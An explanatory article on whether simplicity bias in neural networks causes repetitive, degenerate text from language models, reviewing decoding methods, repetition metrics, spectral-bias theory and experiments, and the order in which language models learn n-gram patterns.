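# Simplicity bias in neural networks and repetitive text from language models

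## What are simplicity bias and degenerate text, and how might one cause the other?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to represent or learn simple patterns more readily than complicated ones. Degenerate text is language model output that is repetitive, generic or incoherent even though the model gives it a high probability. One hypothesis is that simplicity bias is a cause of degenerate text. Repeating earlier words is a simple pattern, so language models may learn it early in training and keep giving it too much probability afterwards.

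The most obvious kind of degenerate text is the loop, in which a model keeps repeating the same word, phrase or sentence until the output reaches its length limit. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, give an example from a small version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it on Wikipedia articles and gave it the opening of an entry on the English actor Robert Boulter. The model wrote several passable sentences about films and family, then repeated "He was the first actor to be cast in a television series" more than a dozen times, up to the end of the passage.

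Loops became rarer as models grew and developers trained them on better examples of instructions and answers. But *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that severe loops have returned in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. Its input is the sequence of tokens so far, the context, and its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole text:

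P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

At each step, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function then raises e to each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one.

Developers train the model on human-written text by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

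where xₜ is the token that really comes next. Giving the right token a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, giving it 0.01 costs 4.6, and a certain and correct prediction costs nothing. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies with which each token follows each context. Nothing in the formula rewards repetition as such. A model that fitted human writing perfectly would give repeated words exactly the probability that human usage warrants, so any excess is a failure of fit.

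Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, which start out random. At each step, it works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss on a batch of text, and makes that change. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers see what the network had learned by a given point. Developers often stop training before the model fits its training text as closely as it could. They measure the loss on separate, held-out text and stop when it no longer falls, because after that the network is mostly memorising.

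Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, is easier to interpret than the loss itself. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. A good model has low perplexity on human text, but very low perplexity on generated text suggests that the output is too predictable.

### Choosing the next token

A trained language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding method uses these probabilities to produce text. Suppose three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the first. Pure sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it picks the third about one time in ten. Beam search extends several partial continuations at once and keeps those with the highest total probability.

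The temperature t adjusts the randomness. The decoder divides every logit by t before applying softmax. With t = 1 nothing changes, and with t = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As t approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding.

Other methods cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p, then rescales those probabilities. In the example, setting p = 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, now at 0.67 and 0.33. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose combined probability is too high, so pure sampling repeatedly draws them. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller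 and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such cut-offs work, which is that discarding tokens below a threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has nonzero probability in the true distribution.

These settings still matter for commercial models. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 because lower values may lead to looping, particularly on hard mathematical or reasoning tasks. For a later model, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page states that the service ignores any custom temperature. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* page, which covers an open model from Alibaba, warns in capitals against greedy decoding in reasoning mode because it can lead to endless repetition.

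### Text that is too probable

Holtzman and colleagues named degeneration and gave it its standard description. They had GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million weights, continue the openings of web documents, and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in a phrase of at least two tokens that occurred three or more times in a row. They also used GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of each generated passage and of the human originals.

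| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Nearly three quarters of the passages generated by greedy decoding ended in a loop. The figure for beam search was lower, partly because wide beams tend to end the text early. Pure sampling rarely looped but often produced gibberish, with a perplexity well above that of human text. Nucleus sampling came close to human text in both repetition and perplexity.

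Measured by perplexity, human text is much less probable per token under the model than the loops are. This suggests that the loops don't arise because the search missed better sentences with even higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the gap is a property of language itself. People avoid stating the obvious, so ordinary prose often uses less predictable, more informative words, and text that maximises probability at every step will not resemble it. They doubted that larger models with the same training objective would fix the problem.

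A loop in greedy output does not by itself prove that the model assigns too much probability to repetition. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads, even though that sequence is extremely unlikely. Greedy decoding from a perfect model of the coin would therefore output heads forever.

Repetitive loops are worst in open-ended writing, such as stories, where many continuations are acceptable. They are less of a problem in translation and summarisation, where the source text constrains the output.

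### Measuring repetition and quality

The repetition rate is the share of tokens that already occur within a set number of preceding tokens, called the window, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the window. For example, suppose each word in "the cat sat on the mat and the dog sat" is a token. If the window covers the whole sentence, the second and third "the" and the second "sat" are repeats, so the rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. With a window of four tokens, the second "sat" no longer counts because the first is seven tokens back, and the rate drops to 20%.

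A repetition rate also means little without a human baseline, because good prose often repeats words. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that 49% of the tokens in human-written text had already appeared in the preceding 128 tokens.

Distinct-n measures the repetition of phrases. It is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams, so a low value means heavy repetition. All nine bigrams, or two-word sequences, in the sentence about the cat are different, so its distinct-2 is 100% even though some words repeat. Ten copies of the sentence about the first actor in a television series contain 129 bigrams, counting each full stop as a token, and only 13 of them are different, so the distinct-2 is about 10%. Some researchers report the complement, the share of n-grams that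 are repeats. Welleck and colleagues found that this share was 43% in a model's greedy output and 0.5% in human text.

A model can avoid repetition by producing nonsense, so researchers also need a measure of general quality. One such measure is perplexity under a separate, larger model. Another is MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. Generated text can go wrong by including passages that people would almost never write, such as loops, or by leaving out things that people do write, as when a decoding method cuts off rare words. To capture both errors, MAUVE uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, sorts the vectors into clusters, and counts the human and generated texts in each cluster. It then measures how far each of the two resulting histograms departs from various mixtures of both.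 Plotting one error against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is the score. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical, and values near 0 mean that they have little in common. Some papers, including Guan and Huang's, multiply the score by 100.

### The hypothesis in four links

Researchers have not agreed on what causes degenerate text. In 2019 Welleck and colleagues listed the network's architecture, the nature of human language and the training objective as possible causes, and argued mainly for the objective. *DharmaOCR* (2026) still describes degeneration as having no single root cause. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, distinguishes explanations based on repetition in the training data from those based on copying mechanisms inside the trained network, and points out that nobody has tested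 them against each other across a broad set of independently trained models.

Guan and Huang stated the explanation from simplicity bias explicitly. Spelled out, it has four links:

1. Neural networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones.
2. Repeating an earlier token is a simple pattern.
3. A model whose training ends short of a perfect fit gives repetition too much probability.
4. The decoding method turns this excess into a loop.

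To test whether a network learns simple patterns first, researchers need to choose a measure of simplicity before training starts and use checkpoints to see when the network learns each pattern. Guan and Huang rely on spectral bias, the form of simplicity bias in which networks learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. For language, the claim would fail if the order of learning depended on something other than simplicity, such as how often each pattern occurs in the training text.

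It is harder to say whether repetition counts as simple. Guan and Huang suggest only that simple repetitive patterns may correspond to the slowly varying parts of a function. They leave the source of the bias open, but mention the Transformer (the network design behind GPT-2 and most later language models), the loss and token-by-token generation as possible sources. One reason to call repetition simple is that "copy something from the context" is a short rule that works for text on any subject. But calling it simple only because networks learn it early would make the argument circular. It helps to have an independent measure, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects how poorly a sequence compresses and is low for repetitive sequences.

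Repetition rates can also be misleading. A network that has learned only that "the" is a common English word, and predicts it everywhere, will have a repetition rate close to 100% without copying anything. A good experiment has to separate copying from the effect of word frequency. It should include untrained networks too, because a tendency to repeat that exists before training comes from the architecture rather than the order of learning.

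A test for overrating has to use human-written context. If the context is the model's own output, the repetition may result from an early mistake that led to text unlike its training data. Welleck and colleagues gave their model human text and found that its most probable next word was one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words people had actually written. This is suggestive but weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect model's top predictions can differ in frequency from the real outcomes. In the coin example, its top prediction is heads on every toss, although only 60% of tosses are heads. A stricter test would add up the probability that the model gives to *all* the words already used, and compare the total with how often human writers reuse one. If the two agree in a finished model, the third link is wrong and loops need another explanation.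 If the link holds, the excess ought to shrink as training brings the model closer to a full fit.

Greedy decoding can magnify a small excess in the probability of repetition. If a repeated token has a probability of 0.40 and the best new token has 0.38, greedy decoding always picks the repeat, while sampling picks it 40% of the time. The repeat then becomes part of the context, and Holtzman and colleagues observed that each further repetition of a phrase raises its probability. They also compared decoding methods on the same model and found that the share of loops ranged from under 1% to over 70%, which partly supports this account. The comparison cannot show that the model must overrate repetition for loops to occur, because a perfect model might also loop under greedy decoding. A better test would run greedy decoding on two models that overrate repetition to different degrees and check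 whether the one with the larger excess loops more often. If loops were also frequent under pure sampling, greedy choice would not be essential. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a recent finding that a higher temperature reduces looping without removing its cause, as one would expect if decoding triggers loops that originate in the model's probabilities.

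## Why do neural networks learn simple patterns first?

When gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to correct the output for one input, the outputs for similar inputs change too. The network therefore learns a pattern quickly when similar inputs have similar outputs, since almost every correction helps, and slowly when their outputs differ, because the corrections largely cancel.

### The eigenvalue calculation

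We assume that the network's output responds linearly to changes in its weights. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) showed that training approaches this linear behaviour as the layers become infinitely wide. We also assume that training minimises squared loss, which is half the squared difference between output and target, summed over the examples.

The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a correction at input x′ spills over to input x. Formally, it is the dot product of two gradients, which list how strongly the outputs at x and x′ respond to each weight. With small steps, the outputs f on the training examples change at the rate

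df/dt = −η K (f − y)

where y holds the targets, η is the learning rate, t is training time and K is the table of kernel values for every pair of examples.

The spillover makes this equation awkward, because every example affects every other. Eigenvectors untangle it. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the examples that shrinks during training without changing shape, and its eigenvalue λ sets how fast it shrinks:

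remaining error along pattern k = e^(−η λₖ t) × initial error

For two training inputs that are nearly alike, the kernel might be 0.505 between each input and itself and 0.495 between the two. In one eigenvector, both outputs are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, and the eigenvalue is 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. In the other, they are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, and the eigenvalue is 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. When ηt reaches 5, the shared error has fallen to e⁻⁵, or about 0.7% of its initial size, while the opposite error is still at e⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 95%.

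If the targets are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0, the network now outputs about 0.52 and 0.47. It has learned the average of the two targets but almost nothing about the difference between them. Reducing the error in the difference to 0.7% takes a hundred times as long.

The same reasoning explains why smooth patterns have large eigenvalues in general. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) works out the case of inputs spread evenly around a circle. There the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, and the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. Multiplying by the kernel amounts to taking a weighted average over neighbouring inputs, which hardly changes a slow wave but nearly cancels the peaks and troughs of a fast one. The eigenvalue of a wave with k cycles falls roughly as 1/k², so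 the training time grows as k².

Basri and colleagues then measured how long real networks took to learn a single wave to within 5% error. The time grew as the wave's frequency k raised to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, both in shallow networks and in deep ones with five or ten hidden layers. One exception was a two-layer network without bias terms, the constants normally added to each unit's input. It can learn a wave with four cycles but cannot represent one with three. How easy a pattern is to learn therefore depends on the architecture as well as the pattern.

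### Where the calculation stops holding

The formula requires the kernel to stay fixed during training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) showed that the kernel's change shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width, so the formula is a good approximation for very wide networks under squared loss. But in the practical deep networks tested in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), the kernel changed rapidly at the start of training. Within three or four passes through the training data, it outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. These networks were learning new features of the data, which the fixed-kernel formula leaves out.

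Language models use cross-entropy loss, which causes a further problem. Under squared loss, the corrections stop once the output equals the target. Under cross-entropy, a network that already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 can keep lowering its loss indefinitely by raising that answer's logit. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that for two standard kinds of network, the kernel eventually moves away from the fixed one at any finite width. Their proof concerns training that never ends, so it doesn't establish how well the formula describes the early part of a run. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) restores a nearly constant kernel by modifying the training objective, but ordinary language models don't use that modification.

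The tendency to learn simple patterns first holds in more settings than the formula does. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks learned simpler mappings faster under both squared loss and cross-entropy. The exception was a ResNet, a type of image network, which learned simpler mappings faster with plain gradient descent but more complex ones faster with Adam, an optimiser also common in language model training. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) also found that the strength of the bias in transformers depends on the optimiser. With sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of gradient descent designed to find flat regions of the loss, networks learned the different directions of variation in the data more evenly.

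### Experiments on spectral bias

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) tested the learning order directly in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50, and measured how much of each wave the network had learned as training went on. It learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one, so that missing it added far more to the error.

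They then trained a network to completion and nudged its weights in random directions. The high frequencies deteriorated first, which suggests that they rely on more precise weight settings.

Zhi-Qin John Xu and colleagues studied the same effect under the name "frequency principle". *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reviews this work and shows the same low-to-high order on a curve with three frequencies. According to the review, conventional iterative methods for solving systems of equations capture high frequencies first, so learning low frequencies first is not a general feature of step-by-step computation. In an experiment by Basri and colleagues, a network fitted a wave with 4 cycles after 50 epochs but needed about 22,000 epochs to fit one with 14 cycles. The k² rule alone would make the second wave only about 12 times slower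 to learn, so it does not explain the whole gap.

Real data are harder to analyse because an image has hundreds of dimensions. Rahaman and colleagues handled this by adding noise to the targets for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Low-frequency noise worsened the network's performance on held-out images. High-frequency noise hardly affected its best performance on them, because the network matched the true labels after about 200 steps, before it had fitted the noise. Its held-out performance got worse with further training.

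*Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) found the same order in a classifier's boundary between categories. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured spectral bias in modern image classifiers.

The MNIST result shows how stopping training early can leave a network with only the simple part of a pattern. This usually helps when the complicated part is noise, but not when it consists of the rules for when writers avoid repetition. None of these experiments tests the second case, because they all use curves or images.

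### Learning in stages

In the fixed-kernel calculation, the network starts learning every pattern at once, but at different speeds. Deep networks often learn in stages instead, with long plateaus in the loss followed by sudden drops. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) explained these stages using deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of weight matrices.

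A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently. Each relationship between inputs and outputs has a strength s, which measures how strongly the two are correlated in the data. In a network with two weight matrices, the amount u that the network has learned of this relationship grows as

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is one over the learning rate. The factor u appears because each matrix receives a correction in proportion to the other. While both are tiny, almost nothing happens. As they grow they speed each other up, and growth slows again when u approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, and the time to learn a relationship is roughly proportional to 1/s.

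Suppose that two relationships have strengths of 1 and 0.1, and that u starts at 0.001 for both. At t = 4.6τ, the network has learned 90% of the stronger relationship but only about 2.4% of the weaker one. It doesn't learn half of the weaker one until about t = 23τ. At checkpoints between these times, the network would appear to have learned the stronger relationship and little or nothing of the weaker one.

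Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network trained on the same task followed similar curves, though they expected the similarity to depend on the problem.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the theory to attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its context. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which can select different information. In the paper's account, a solution is simple if it needs few units, which are neurons or attention heads depending on the architecture.

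The stages arise because a large network can behave exactly like a smaller one, for example when all but one of its heads have zero weights. If the smaller network has reached its best solution, the large one is at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions would still reduce the loss. Training slows to a plateau near this point, then speeds up as another head comes into use, and the process repeats.

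In the simplified attention model that Zhang and colleagues analysed, a head whose weights happen to start larger grows faster. The gap widens, so one head becomes useful while the others' weights are still near zero. Zhang and colleagues correctly predicted that adding heads would shorten the plateaus, because the largest starting weights would then be closer together. They also predicted that giving all the relationships in the data equal strength would shorten the plateaus in attention models but not remove them. In linear networks, where the stages come from differences in strength, equalising the strengths removes every plateau except the first.

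Larger random starting weights make the stages less distinct, and some architectures probably don't have them. The analysis of training over time covers only two-layer networks, and the attention model omits softmax. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that proving deeper networks learn this way throughout training is an open problem. For a full-size transformer, the theory gives a plausible mechanism and a definition of simplicity to test. A copying rule that one or two attention heads can carry out would count as simple under that definition.

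### What counts as simple?

Researchers define simplicity in several other ways, which don't always agree. In work on spectral bias, a function is simpler if its output varies more slowly as the input changes. Another definition is based on the statistics that a network needs. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) found that networks first use low-order statistics, such as the average image in each category and the correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later use relationships among larger groups of pixels. Language models likewise learn shorter n-grams before longer ones.

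A third definition of simplicity is low sensitivity, which means that changing one part of the input rarely changes the output. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers have difficulty learning highly sensitive functions. These functions require sharp solutions, which small changes to the weights would spoil.

In the most general definition, a pattern is simple if it has a short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. The letters "ab" repeated 500 times have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can state the pair and the number of repeats. A thousand random letters have high complexity, because the program has to contain nearly all of them. Changing the programming language changes the result by at most a constant that depends on the two languages.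 No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers estimate it with compression methods such as Lempel-Ziv.

Parity is an example of how far these definitions can diverge. The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even.

| Definition of simple | Is parity simple? |
|---|---|
| Low frequency: the output varies slowly | No, it alternates as fast as possible |
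| Low-order statistics: averages and pairs reveal the answer | No, any incomplete set of digits says nothing about it |
| Low sensitivity: changing one digit rarely matters | No, changing any digit reverses the answer |
| Short description | Yes, one line of code computes it |

Parity is hard for neural networks to learn. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network with 32 binary inputs to report both the value of one input and the parity of four others. It learned the single value almost immediately and the parity much later, although it eventually got both right. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a result that the number of training steps standard networks need to find the parity of k inputs among n grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k. With 32 inputs, there are 35,960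 possible groups of four, and getting three of the four right gives no sign that the network is close.

So a short program is not enough to make a pattern easy to learn. The description-length view could still hold if we measure programs in a language that suits the network. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* describes work that did this with RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer, and found that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP program that fits their training data. The definition of simplicity then depends on the architecture, as it does for Zhang and colleagues. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that the bias also depends heavily on the choice of activation function, the nonlinear operation inside each unit.

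Repetition is simple by most of these standards. Always predicting a common word such as "the" is simple by all of them, because the output never changes. Copying the previous token has a short description and depends on a single position, so changing any other token has no effect. It is also fairly low-order, because it relates pairs of tokens. Its frequency is much less clear, because tokens have no natural order like the points on a curve. Whether the rule varies slowly therefore depends on how the model represents them. Guan and Huang based their explanation on spectral bias, the definition that is hardest to apply to text.

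### The compression account

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, proposed a rule for when a network moves from a simple feature to a complicated one. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, one for the model and one for whatever the model fails to predict. The best model minimises

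model cost + N × excess data cost per example

where N is the number of training examples. The excess data cost is the average number of extra bits needed because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. A complicated feature is worth adopting once its total saving on the data exceeds the extra cost of describing it.

For example, suppose that a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the simple rule has the lower total, at 600 bits against 1,200. The totals are equal at 2,500 examples. With 10,000 examples, the better rule has the lower total, at 2,100 bits against 5,100.

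The account therefore predicts that networks trained on more data will rely on more complicated features, and that they will need more data to switch if the complicated feature takes more bits to describe or saves fewer bits per example. Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether coloured MNIST digits were smaller or greater than five. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and shape was a harder but better one. In another version, a small watermark helped to predict the answer, but using it meant memorising a set of arbitrary patterns.

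Networks trained on different amounts of data switched from one feature to another, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks moved from colour to shape as the data grew, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the move from shape to watermark.

The agreement is strong, but the test is less independent than it looks. Marty and colleagues estimated how complex each feature is by training networks on that feature alone and adding up the extra loss before they had learned it. In effect, a feature counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that how quickly networks learn each feature on its own predicts which one they will use when several are available. It doesn't explain why some features are quicker to learn. The real networks also shifted gradually between features, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

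Applied to text, the account suggests that a network would learn a general copying rule early, because the rule is simple and useful on every subject. The network would need more data before the benefit of more detailed rules, about when writers avoid repeating themselves, outweighed their added complexity. Any excess repetition should then shrink as the training data grow, provided the network has the capacity and training time to use them.

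### Frequency or simplicity?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Position*, a paper arguing for more research on how models develop during training. Perhaps networks just learn whatever occurs most often in their training data. Simple patterns might come first only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes them common. Biderman and colleagues also point out that the biases towards low frequencies and towards low-order statistics are separate findings, and that neither straightforwardly generalises the other. A preference for common patterns might account for both.

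The mathematics gives this objection some support. In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, learning speed depends on the strength of a correlation across the whole dataset, which rises when a pattern occurs more often. The eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel also depend on how common a pattern is. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculated them for a linear network whose training data form clusters. When the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue for cluster k is

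λₖ = σ² + πₖ ‖μₖ‖²

where σ² is the average variance within the clusters, πₖ is the share of examples in cluster k and ‖μₖ‖ is the distance of its centre from zero. Take two clusters with centres at distance 1, holding 95% and 5% of the data, and let σ² be 0.01. Their eigenvalues are 0.96 and 0.06, so the network learns the common pattern 16 times as fast, although the two are equally simple. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) similarly found that the speed of learning in a given region depends both on how fast the target varies there and on how many training examples fall there.

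How often a pattern occurs can't fully explain why networks learn simple patterns first. Basri and colleagues spread their inputs evenly around the circle and still found that networks took longer to learn fast waves. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, every example contained both the single-input feature and the parity feature, and the network had to report both every time, yet it still learned the easy one first. Someone who favors the frequency explanation could reply that a given value of one binary input appears in half the examples, while a given combination of four appears in only a sixteenth. If each combination counts as a separate pattern, the harder feature consists of rarer patterns. The dispute then depends partly on whether "how often a pattern occurs" can be defined without already including the pattern's complexity.

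The objection is serious for language models. Repetition is simple, but Welleck and colleagues' count showed that it is also common in human text, so a model could learn to repeat early just because repetition is common.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying frequency and simplicity independently. It could follow Lampinen and colleagues, who also varied how common each feature was, although they mainly measured how strongly the trained network represented it. A version for text could use artificial sequences of numbered tokens with two rules. The simple rule copies the token four places back. The complicated rule adds the numbers of the last four tokens and takes the remainder after dividing by the vocabulary size. A marker before each prediction shows which rule applies, and both rules determine the next token completely, so applying either one reduces the loss by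 the same amount. The researcher then trains separate networks on data in which copying accounts for 10%, 50% or 90% of the marked predictions, and tests checkpoints from each network to see which rule it learns first.

If only frequency matters, each network should learn the more common rule first, or both rules at the same time when the split is 50%. If simplicity also matters, networks should learn copying first at 50% and perhaps even at 10%. The share at which the order reverses would show how much more common the complex rule must be to make up for its complexity.

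Leaving out some of the markers would also test whether the network overestimates the probability of repetition. If copying is correct 10% of the time at unmarked positions where the two rules give different answers, an accurate model gives the copied token a probability of 0.10 there. A checkpoint that consistently gave it 0.30 would be overestimating the probability of a simple but rare pattern.

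## In what order do language models learn the patterns of text?

Early in training, a language model's predictions mostly reflect how common each token is. Later they reflect the frequencies of bigrams, then those of longer n-grams, and finally patterns that span the whole context.

Researchers detect these stages by comparing the network with much simpler models of text. A unigram model gives each token a probability equal to its share of the training text, whatever the context. A bigram model uses only the last token. If "York" follows 40% of the occurrences of "New" in the training text, the model gives "York" a probability of 0.40 after "New". A 5-gram model uses the last four tokens. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* proved that the frequencies of short n-grams are the text equivalent of low-order statistics in images.

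### From single tokens to longer n-grams

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four networks on books and Wikipedia articles. Two were transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. BERT fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides. At about 200 points during training, they measured how well each network predicted 611 words that young children learn, using surprisal, the loss on the correct word in bits.

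An untrained network gives every token about the same probability, which here meant a surprisal of 14.9 bits. The surprisals then moved towards those of a unigram model, even for rare words such as "lollipop", where this made the predictions worse.

Chang and Bergen also compared the networks' full set of probabilities with those of unigram and bigram models, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. All four networks approached the unigram distribution early in training and then moved away from it. They kept approaching the bigram distribution for a while, then moved away from that too. Any network that improves will get somewhat closer to the word frequencies, because they carry some information about the right answer. A network that later moves away from them had been relying on them too heavily.

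The overlap between unigrams and bigrams complicates such comparisons. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits a bigram probability into two parts:

log p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = log p(xₜ) + PMI(xₜ; xₜ₋₁)

The last term, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much the previous token changes the probability of the next. If a token makes up 1% of all text but 4% of the tokens after a certain other token, this term is log 4. A network that has learned only token frequencies gets the first term right, so its predictions will correlate with bigram probabilities even though it has learned nothing about pairs. According to Chang and Bergen, this overlap explains most of the networks' initial movement toward the bigram distribution. But the networks kept getting closer to the bigram distribution after they had started to move away from the unigram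 distribution, which is the evidence for a separate bigram stage.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* used artificial text to test the order in which Pythia models learn patterns. Pythia is a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and public checkpoints. The researchers built unigram and bigram models from Pythia's training data, generated text with them, and measured each checkpoint's loss on that text. Text from a bigram model has realistic pairs of tokens but lacks longer patterns. A checkpoint that relies on bigrams should predict this text well, while one that has learned to predict grammatical sentences should do worse.

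The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for unigram text and then for bigram text. It rose until about step 1,000, then fell again. The second fall seems to have a different cause. In the largest model, later checkpoints predicted the end of each sequence better than the beginning, so they were using the earlier part of the sequence to infer the statistics of the text. For bigram text, this ability appeared only after step 8,000.

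That timing matters for the hypothesis about repetition, because copying also requires a model to use what it has just read. Induction heads are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Similarly, earlier research cited in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found that these heads develop only after a model has learned the n-grams of its training data, so copying from the context may be a simple pattern, but it isn't the first one that language models learn.

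Michaelov and colleagues ran the broadest test of the n-gram order. They examined 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint separately, including transformers with up to 12 billion weights and small versions of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. The models were trained on two different collections of text. For words in about 78,000 sentences that did not occur in that text, the researchers correlated each model's log-probabilities with those of n-gram models. In every type of model, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by each longer n-gram in turn, up to 5-grams. When the researchers trained the three designs on the same text in the same order, the predictions of any two networks correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards.

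They then predicted the log-probabilities from three quantities at once: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. At first the weight on frequency rose sharply, while the weight on 5-gram probability stayed near zero. Then the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose, before both levelled off. When the frequency weight peaked, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. At the end of training they still explained at least half. Larger models moved further away from word frequency, perhaps because they have more capacity for other patterns.

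In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) found a similar order in grammar. They used 67 sets of a thousand sentence pairs and checked whether a model gave the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability than the incorrect one. A small GPT-2 at first had strengths and weaknesses like those of a unigram model. Later it resembled a bigram model more than any other n-gram model.

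In between, the best match was a network that tracked which words had come before but not their order, so the sequence of n-grams only roughly describes the early stages. Choshen and colleagues also found that performance on some test sets got worse with training. In one, always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself" gives a perfect score, so a network can do well with this crude rule and then lose points as it learns a better one.

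### What remains of the early stages

A fully trained model still contains the simple patterns it learned first. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that a single direction in a model's internal vectors encodes the frequencies of all tokens. Untrained Pythia models lack this direction, but it appears within a few thousand training steps. The fully trained versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia all have it.

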